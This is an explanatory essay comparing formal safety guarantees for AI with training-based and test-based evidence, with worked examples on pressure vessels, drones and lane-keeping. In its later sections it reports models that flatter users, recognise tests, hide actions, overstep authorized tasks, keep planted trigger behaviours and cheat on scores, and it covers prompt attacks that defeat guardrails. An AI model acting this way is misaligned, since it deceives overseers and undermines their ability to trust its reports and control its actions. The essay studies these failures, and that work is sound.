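The verifier looks for a proof that covers every disturbance the model allows. With a target of 90, it can prove that the pressure never passes 96, because the pressure starts at 80, and if p is at most 96, then p′ is at most 48 + 45 + 3 = 96. The plant therefore accepts the proposal. If the AI system had proposed 97 instead, three minutes of the worst disturbances would have taken the pressure from 80 to just over 100. The verifier would have found no proof, and the plant would have kept its old setting.

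The verifier's check doesn't depend on how the AI system chose its target, so the system can be a large neural network that nobody understands. This is a considerable advantage, because researchers can prove little about large networks themselves.

Since the world model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the pressure jumps by 20 psi in a minute, the model has failed, and a simpler backup controller should take over. The backup has to suit the setting. It might close the valve in a chemical plant, but it can't switch off the steering of a car on a motorway.

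The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a certainty, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally like the public to deliberate on how much risk to accept. They are stricter about the world model, which should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, overestimating those effects if necessary. Even a model of one pressure vessel would have to account for a corroded wall and a pressure gauge stuck at 80.

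The grades measure how much safety each component would provide if someone succeeded in building it, not how likely anyone is to succeed.

| Component | Lowest grade | A middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: no explicit model | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
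| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The vessel would score 3 for its world model if experts had audited the model, 3 for its specification and 10 for its one-line proof. A chatbot trained on people's ratings and then put through standard tests would score roughly 0, 1 and 2 on the same three measures. Dalrymple and colleagues count only verifiers that score 8 or above as strong. A verifier that scores 8 can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered, and one that scores 9 produces a sound upper limit on the probability of failure.

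A high grade for one component doesn't make up for a low grade for another. A grade 1 world model is a neural network trained to simulate the world, and even a flawless proof about such a simulator applies to the real world only as far as the simulation is accurate. Grades can also differ within one system. For example, engineers might model a robot's motors very precisely and the people around it much more roughly.

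### Certificates

The number 96 is a small example of a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but makes a claim easy to check. Anyone who has it can confirm the pressure limit in one line. This matters a great deal if an untrusted AI system supplies the proof, because people need to trust only the checker. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) cite a checker for general mathematics that is only 300 lines of Python.

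For systems that change over time, the classic certificate is the Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who introduced it in 1892. It assigns each state of the system a number that is zero at the desired state, positive elsewhere, and always falling as the system moves. If there were no disturbances in the vessel, V = (p − 90)² would work. The gap to the target would halve each minute, so V would fall to a quarter of its value each minute and the pressure would settle at 90. The energy of a pendulum with friction can be used in much the same way. One can prove that the pendulum will never swing higher than its starting point, without calculating where it will be at any moment.

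There is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function for a complicated system. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a neural network to produce candidate functions and used a solver to search for states where a candidate failed. They added those states to the training data. A bad candidate slows the process but doesn't compromise safety, because the solver must verify the function before anyone relies on it.

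Some disturbances have no firm upper limit, and then the most one can prove is that harm is unlikely. The usual certificate for this is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Suppose a drone hovers 20 metres from a wall. Each second it moves a metre towards the wall with probability ⅓ and a metre away with probability ⅔, regardless of what happened before. Let x be how many metres closer it is than when it started, and let V = 2ˣ. The expected value of V a second later is

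⅓ × 2ˣ⁺¹ + ⅔ × 2ˣ⁻¹ = ⅔ × 2ˣ + ⅓ × 2ˣ = 2ˣ.

So V doesn't rise on average. It starts at 1, is never negative, and would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, at the wall. If the drone had more than one chance in 1,048,576 of reaching the wall, the average of V would exceed 1, which is impossible. The drone therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the wall, however long it flies. Checking this takes a line of algebra, although coming up with 2ˣ takes some skill.

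### The argument that only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro subtitle their paper "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people across most tasks. In their plan, computers, DNA synthesizers and drones would refuse to run any software that lacked a proof of compliance with agreed rules. Their argument needs five premises:

1. Very capable AI systems, or people using them, will search any protection for flaws and exploit what they find.
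2. In such a contest, tests and other evidence can't establish safety, because an adversary can manipulate them.
3. If a system has no proof of safety, some way to make it unsafe exists.
4. People can describe machines, their surroundings and unacceptable outcomes precisely enough to prove things about them.
5. AI can produce the verified software and its proofs quickly, without much loss of performance.

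The argument depends on two claims, that proof is necessary and that it is possible, and each needs its own evidence. If only proof could make such systems safe, but nobody could supply it, the sensible conclusion would be not to build them. Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether human survival is worth spending $1 trillion on, or $50 trillion, but that question matters only if spending can produce the guarantee.

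Dalrymple and colleagues defend a weaker claim. They agree that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system, but they accept probabilistic bounds as well as certainties, and they recommend a portfolio that includes less expensive methods. They also say their framework may not be the only source of quantitative guarantees. For example, researchers might extract a readable set of rules from a neural network and prove properties of those rules directly.

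The premise about adversaries is plausible. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical result that if training makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt will still bring it out. A persistent attacker can keep looking for that prompt. But imperfect protection can still be useful. Banks use safes that a thief with enough time could open, because the alarm limits the time available. Tegmark and Omohundro would answer that humanity can't recover from the worst AI disasters as a bank recovers from a burglary. That is a good reason to want proof, but not to dismiss imperfect protection while nothing better exists.

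### What Gödel's theorem establishes

Tegmark and Omohundro use the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1929, to argue that a system is unsafe if no proof of its safety exists. Mathematicians start from axioms, which are statements they assume, and many mathematical structures may satisfy the same axioms. Gödel showed that, in the standard logic of mathematics, any statement true in all those structures can be proved from the axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, it fails in at least one structure that satisfies the axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that there must be a way to violate the property, and that a powerful AI system may find it.

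But the violation may occur only in the model. The proposal of 97 psi can't be proved safe because the model allows three bad minutes in a row. If disturbances in the real plant never exceed 1 psi, the pressure can't pass 99 psi and the proposal is safe. In that case, the proof is missing because the engineers don't know enough about the plant.

The inference does hold for a computer with finite memory whose program and possible inputs are all known. But the exhaustive search that would give the answer is usually far too large to run, as it is for neural networks.

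Gödel's theorem also doesn't establish whether the axioms are true of the world. A proof covers every structure that satisfies the axioms, and only measurement can show whether the physical system is one of them. Most proofs about software, for example, assume that memory keeps what the program wrote. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could flip bits in some memory chips by rapidly and repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, an attack now known as Rowhammer. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, but an attacker who uses Rowhammer doesn't need to, because the proof's assumption about memory is false. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physics of the hardware. They propose building up from simple components, such as sensors and memory, that have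 their own physical proofs. The remaining untested assumptions would then be about physics, which scientists understand much better.

### Missing rules and missing data

*On Controllability of AI (2020)* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". This is probably the least serious of the difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate for everyday conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

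The harder problem is using the laws of physics to predict the effects people care about. No one can calculate from the behaviour of electrons whether a new virus will spread. Biologists use rules found by experiment, which have many gaps and exceptions. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium that researchers had stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, each with some 20,000 protein-coding genes, and a virus may take weeks to cause harm.

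Even with complete rules, a model would need data on the starting state of whatever it predicts. To predict what a drug will do to a patient, it would need data on the state of that patient's cells. In 2024, scientists at Google and Harvard published a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of the whole brain at that resolution would take up about a million times as much, and it would show how the cells were arranged but not what they were doing. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that, for this reason, even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, and they suggest inferring the missing facts cautiously from observations.

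The pendulum shows that a proof doesn't require a complete simulation. A world model can also use cautious assumptions in place of detail. To prove that a car won't hit a pedestrian, engineers can assume that she might run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second and require the car to be safe in every case, instead of predicting what she will do. If she is 9 metres from the car's path, she needs at least three seconds to reach it. A car that travels at 10 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in two and a half seconds, before she can reach its path.

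This caution limits what the car can do. On a busy street, people stand a metre from the traffic and could step into it within a third of a second. That is less than the car's reaction time, so no speed above zero is provably safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, engineers at the driving-technology company Mobileye, responded to this problem with a weaker specification in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Under their rules, the car never causes an accident, provided that other people behave within reasonable limits. Somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and people who behave unreasonably can still get hurt.

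Designers can also arrange a system's surroundings to make a proof easy. If a factory robot works inside a cage that cuts its power when the door opens, a proof of its safety needs no model of human behaviour. This extends the earlier reply to Rice's theorem, that developers can design systems with proof in mind, to the physical world. The approach works well for factories and data centres, but it is less useful for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because isolating it from them would defeat its purpose.

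Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that an AI system would need to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a danger to humanity, so accurate world models must be possible if the danger is real. But an AI system could find one harmful plan that works without anyone having the model a defender needs, which has to cover all harmful plans. The system's knowledge might also be stored in weights that no person can read.

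A physical guarantee also needs evidence that the actual machine matches the one described in the proof. A buyer can check the proof for a drone in seconds but can't see whether the factory fitted a different chip. Tegmark and Omohundro want devices to detect tampering and erase their own cryptographic keys in response. They admit that attackers could then easily disable a device by setting off its sensors. Somebody would probably still have to inspect factories and machines.

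### Competing with unverified systems

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used Python testing tool Hypothesis, argues that supporters of formal methods claim too much. He likes these methods and wants them to be part of AI safety work. But he thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

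The two activities overlap more than this suggests, since engineers can't write a world model without asking what could go wrong. Writing the answers as mathematics takes extra work but makes them easier to criticize. A regulator who reads "disturbances never exceed 3 psi" can ask for the measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the effort falls with repetition. A developer has to test each new model afresh, but could reuse an existing specification and verifier for the next system with little extra work. This should hold for brakes and data centres, where the requirements change slowly. In a new field, developers have nothing to reuse yet, and most of the effort goes into working out the specification and the model.

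Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software can compete with neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems people deploy won't be neural networks. They would use a network to discover how to do a task, then extract the method and rewrite it as ordinary code that a machine can verify. They expect no loss of performance, because they think neural networks are special for learning a method, not for running it. Hatfield-Dodds thinks ordinary code won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so developers will keep using neural networks for those and will still face the risks.

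The evidence so far favours Hatfield-Dodds. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, built a tool that turns small trained networks into Python programs. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers. That was an achievement, since GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, failed on 13 of those 32. But a conversation about someone's tax return is far more complex than binary addition, and nobody knows whether a readable program for it exists. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI system may need general intelligence before it can explain its own knowledge as code, and some researchers would consider that too late.

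Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction about proofs has held up much better. In 2023 they argued that AI would soon prove properties of programs far faster than people could, and Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries suggest that they were right. This removes one of the main practical objections to guaranteed safe AI. Faster proving helps much less with the vessel, where the proof took one line and the work was in measuring the disturbances. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of specifications, with help from AI. An AI system can also suggest world models, but testing them may take laboratory experiments, which a faster theorem prover doesn't speed up. The British research agency ARIA, which funded a programme of this kind under Dalrymple, has since changed direction.

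### When the model leaves something out

Suppose engineers prove that the drone has less than a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the wall, and a machine has checked the proof. They still can't be sure that the world model is complete. Say there is a 1 per cent chance that it omits something important, such as the downdraught from other drones, and a 10 per cent chance of a crash if it does. The total risk is at most

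0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the proved figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible omission.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave the general formula. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster (X) if its argument (A) is right. For example, a report might put the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster in that case, the overall risk is just over one in a million.

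The percentages for the drone are invented, and nobody can measure such things exactly, but 1 per cent is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received close scrutiny, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss the safety report for a particle collider in New York State, which put the yearly risk of a certain planet-destroying accident below two in a billion. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The report had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, and the new limit was even lower.

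Ord and colleagues divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. A machine-checked proof almost eliminates errors of calculation, but not those of theory or model. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, an omission that checking their arithmetic would not have revealed.

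In the drone example, better proofs add almost nothing, whereas work on the model adds a lot.

| Change | Total risk of a crash |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Prove a limit of one in a billion instead of one in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Halve the chance of an omission | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Add a monitor and backup that prevent nine in ten of the crashes caused by omissions | about 1 in 10,000 |
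| Face an attacker who can exploit any omission | about 1 in 100 |

Once a proof is this strong, a laboratory or funder should put further effort into measurements, outside review of the world model, and monitoring. The last row raises a difficulty for Tegmark and Omohundro's argument. They favor proof mainly because adversaries will look for flaws, but a capable adversary will also look for flaws in the world model.

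The error in the drone's model could also be less dramatic. If the wind carries the drone towards the wall 40 per cent of the time rather than a third, the chance that the drone eventually hits the wall is about one in 3,300. If the wind does so half the time, the drone is certain to hit the wall eventually.

Guarantees are stronger over shorter periods of operation. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε of one in a million and one step per second, this lower bound is 99.6 per cent over an hour. Over a year it is practically zero, so the calculation no longer guarantees anything, though an accident isn't certain. They therefore suggest letting a system run for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues.

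Proponents of formal guarantees fairly respond that every way of making AI safe, including behavioural testing, depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions visible. Guarantees can still be useful despite model error, but such error undermines the claim that a proof provides certainty about the physical world. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the physics is bound to be greater than that, so the figure can't represent anyone's real uncertainty.

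### Lanes, runways and DNA

Guarantees have worked best where the relevant part of the world is small and easy to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues note that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. With a camera-guided car, for example, nobody can define "a lane" in terms of pixels, but "the car stays in its lane" is a simple statement about positions.

Engineers can connect the two with a perception contract, which is a limit on how wrong the vision network can be before the car is in danger. Suppose the car can drift 80 centimetres from the centre of the lane before a wheel crosses the line. Several times a second, the network estimates the car's distance d from the centre, and the steering removes half of the estimated distance. Wind moves the car by up to 10 centimetres between corrections. If the estimate is wrong by e, the new distance is ½d − ½e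 plus the effect of the wind. If d is at most 80 and e is at most 60 in either direction, the new distance is at most 40 + 30 + 10 = 80 centimetres. The contract therefore requires the network's error to stay below 60 centimetres whenever the car is in its lane. If it does, the car never leaves the lane. A better contract would vary with position, because a car at the centre can stay in its lane even with an error of 140 centimetres.

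The engineers prove that the contract is sufficient for safety, then test whether the network satisfies it. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues derived such contracts for an electric vehicle and a farm robot from sets of images. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. The analysis identified conditions under which the aircraft lands safely and others that might make landing unsafe, such as a low sun. A pilot or operator can act on this information.

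Part of the guarantee still rests on behavioural evidence. By the same arithmetic as for the failure-free miles, showing that the system stays within a limit of one breach per million images takes about three million varied images without a breach. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so a few days of filming doesn't provide enough variety. But the tests now have a precise target, and an error of 30 centimetres no longer causes alarm.

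DNA synthesis has almost none of the features that make the car manageable. Laboratories order custom DNA from companies or make it on their own machines, and a malicious customer might order part of a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines that refuse to operate without a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that would verify, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a cautious limit. The world model would have to connect molecules to disease and to what customers might do with them. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The number is rhetorical, but he is right that no existing science comes close. Caution works for a car, which can keep a safe distance from pedestrians, but a synthesis machine that refused every sequence whose effects nobody fully understood would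 block most medical research.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a much narrower goal, a synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This is realistic because it requires only a comparison with a list, and engineers can verify software that does this. The weakness is the list, because a redesigned protein may not match it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer, and found that the screening software of the time missed many of the new versions. After the developers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. This is a useful improvement, but it was shown by testing rather than proved.

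Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware could instead enforce a rule that a machine makes only sequences with a valid digital signature from an approved body. Engineers could in principle prove that the machine obeys this rule, much as they did with the filter and the valve. But a committee of biologists would still have to judge which sequences are harmless, and the machine would make any harmful sequence they approved by mistake.

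## What training methods achieve and how strong the evidence for them is

Developers can train a model to be honest or tactful without a formal specification of either, because people can show by example which behaviour they prefer. Similarly, a committee of biologists can often recognize a dangerous DNA order without being able to write a rule that covers every such order. Training produces only a tendency, and the developer has to test the model to find out how strong that tendency is.

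### How comparisons change a model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without defining a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The training took about 900 of these choices, which the person made in less than an hour.

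Developers train language models from comparisons in much the same way. The second model that the developer fits to people's choices between replies is called a reward model, and it gives each reply a score r. Under the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If two replies have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either one, and if reply A leads by 2 points, they choose it about 88 per cent of the time. Once its scores fit the choices people made, the reward model can score millions of replies that nobody has read.

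An algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights to raise the average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce odd text that happens to score well. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model refuses a request for a nerve-agent recipe 20 per cent of the time and supplies one the other 80 per cent, and a refusal scores 4 points more. With β = 1, the odds of a refusal rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e⁴ ≈ 13.6, so the model refuses about 93 per cent of the time. Halving β raises this to about 99.9 per cent, but no finite score difference reduces the probability of the recipe to zero.

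The formula treats each request separately, but training changes weights that the model uses for every request. A model that has learned to refuse a request for one recipe will therefore usually refuse a paraphrase of that request, which an exact-word filter would let through. It may also start to refuse a chemistry student's harmless questions.

Having people compare replies is slow and expensive. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced many of these comparisons with written principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer against a principle, such as one against helping with crimes, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of replies according to the principles, and the developer uses its choices about harmlessness instead of human ones to fit the reward model. A principle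 against manipulation doesn't have to define the word formally, because the model relies on what it has learned about the word from human writing.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that learning from human feedback assumes that raters can recognize good work and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. The first assumption failed in an early OpenAI experiment, in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only looked as if it was grasping the object. It failed again with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025 because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and people like being agreed with. The update had done well on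 the standard tests. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

Bad feedback can do as much damage as a bad specification. It is also harder to find because, unlike a specification, the goal a network has inferred from a hundred thousand comparisons is not something anyone can read line by line.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

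Suppose a trained model safely handles all 3,000 requests in a random sample of real user requests. By the 3/n rule from the autonomous car example, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

If people use the model ten million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 10,000 failures a day. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure and a way to grade them all. Ten thousand failures a day may be tolerable if the model is only giving clumsy advice, but even one may be too many if it gives someone real help with a pathogen.

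The trials also have to be independent, and test sets rarely contain 3,000 distinct scenarios. If a team writes 30 scenarios and rewords each a hundred times, and the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the set provides little more evidence than 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 10 per cent. Grading mistakes usually matter less. A grader that misses one failure in five raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent, unless the failures it misses are all of the same kind.

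### When the requests change

The bound holds only for the mixture of requests the developer sampled. Suppose one request in a thousand is in Zulu, and the model answers half of those unsafely and everything else safely. The overall failure rate is 0.05 per cent, and the model has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If the product becomes popular in Durban and a tenth of requests are in Zulu, the failure rate rises to 5 per cent, fifty times the bound.

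An attacker changes the mix of requests by rewording or disguising a request until the model no longer treats it as harmful. The developer's 3,000 random requests then give no bound on how often the attacker will succeed.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that a test can be nearly perfect on ordinary cases and useless against an opponent. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million small random programs and watched each for a limited time to see whether it performed a forbidden operation. Among the programs whose behaviour he could settle, 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and watching for 128 steps caught all of them. He then tested eight gatekeepers, procedures that decide whether a program may run, on programs written to defeat them. Each of these programs obtained the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then did the opposite. The seven gatekeepers that took shortcuts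 were wrong every time, and only the one that ran the program for the whole period in question was right. Random programs are, however, a poor stand-in for a chatbot's users.

### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that any finite set of guardrails, including filters, written policies and refusal training, has some input that defeats it. Vassilev works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and the final version, Vassilev (2026), appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. NIST presented the result as showing that every AI system has some prompt that makes it ignore its rules.

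The proof assumes that prompts can be of any length and that the policy blocks infinitely many of them. The second assumption is reasonable because adding a harmless sentence to a harmful prompt produces a longer harmful prompt. The proof also assumes that guardrails work by computation, and it represents them as a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and the checker can verify a proof of it.

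Vassilev then adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, a different result from the completeness theorem that Tegmark and Omohundro use. He takes the statement "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are infinitely many blocked prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each program prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of all but finitely many blocked prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. A search program could then go through all the blocked prompts and possible proofs until it found a proof that the checker accepts, and print the corresponding prompt. The search program needs a fixed number of bits, say 10,000, plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If n is one million, the program is about 10,020 bits long, yet it prints a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction,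 so for large n the checker cannot verify the statement for any blocked prompt, even when it is true.

The argument is sound as a result about the length of programs, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the prompts in the proof even come from the set that the policy already blocks. For example, a filter whose single rule is to block everything lets no prompt through. Such a filter would make a chatbot useless, and the conclusion may well be true of every system that is useful enough to sell. But proving that would take a different argument, which would have to include some definition of a harmful request.

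Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real models, which limit the length of a prompt. The limit makes the number of harmful prompts finite, so a complete list could exist in principle, though he notes that nobody has the resources to check every possible prompt. Experience supports his conclusion better than the theorem does. In a large public competition he cites, prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

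His practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that he wants red teams to search constantly for new adversarial prompts, developers to update the guardrails against each one, and operators to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have.

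Some invented figures illustrate what this could achieve. If each attempt costs c and works with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. At 10 pence an attempt and a success rate of one in a thousand, that is £100, which would deter few criminals. If developers cut the success rate to one in ten thousand and close accounts so quickly that each attempt costs £5, the average rises to £50,000. That would stop most petty fraud, but probably not a government or a group that needs only one success and can share the result. The developer also has to keep paying for these defences, because attackers keep looking for ways around them.

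### Models that recognize a test

A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert action, such as hiding relevant information from a user or secretly breaking a rule. In situations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert action fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025).

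This is a large improvement, but after training the model also wrote more often in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert action, which became more common without it, so they could not rule out that it accounted for some of the improvement.

A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will fail more often in use than in testing, and the gap grows with the share of tests it recognizes. If the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in use is the rate in testing divided by 1 − *a*, where *a* is the share of tests it recognizes. At 90 per cent recognition, a bound of 0.1 per cent in testing becomes 1 per cent in use. At 99 per cent it becomes 10 per cent, and if the model recognizes every test, clean results put no bound on its failure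 rate in use, however many there are. Developers can't easily measure the share of tests a model recognizes, because it may recognize a test without mentioning it. Regulators who rely on test results face the same uncertainty.

Training can also fail to remove behaviour that testers never trigger. Dung and Mai cite experiments in which researchers planted a bad behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Standard training, including learning from human feedback, did not reliably remove the behaviour.

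### AI agents that improve training

Training against known failures has become much cheaper. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training program, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received a score, and tried again.

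On each benchmark, a standard set of test questions, a method was scored by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A rise from 40 to 70 per cent closes half the gap. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

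For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimized for a single benchmark, the gains did not generalize. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher.

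Another experiment was closer to what a laboratory does in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, it had a set of about 2,400 examples, and training on them brought the model's score to 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The version that Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Chen and colleagues rejected any data that made the model more likely to notice tests, which partly addresses the worry about evaluation awareness.

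The main limit is that all ten failures already had good tests. Chen and colleagues note that some dangerous failures may have no benchmark, because they are new or were too mild in weaker models to measure, and then the agents have nothing to optimize. They also didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and may have missed other cheating.

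If the result holds up, a funder who cares about training should now pay for new tests before new training methods. A similar shift has happened in formal verification, where machines can write the proofs and the bottleneck is deciding what to prove.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Behavioural evidence is strongest when a model fails. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back.

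The model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had to choose between persistence and staying within limits. The two probably conflict because training that rewards a model for finishing hard tasks also rewards it for carrying on when it should have stopped to ask.

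OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, so the tests changed a commercially important decision. They would have been less useful for a model that had the same faults but was better at recognizing when it was being tested.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports wider monitoring and stricter filters. Neither article compares the two models on deception or overreach, so they don't show how far OpenAI fixed the original problem.

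### Whether other safety work depends on training

InfoCity adds that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. AI systems increasingly do safety work too. Claude wrote the proofs for the 123 software libraries. In the study of training methods, Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code and looked for cheating. If such models are careless or dishonest, the proofs, security code and audits they produce may be faulty. This is a reason to give training a large share of the effort, even for someone mainly interested in proofs or audits.

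Automating alignment research could go wrong even if the models doing it aren't dishonest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research involves many tasks without clear criteria for judging the results, and that people find much of this work hard to supervise. AI systems could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, which would leave developers confident in a model that isn't safe.

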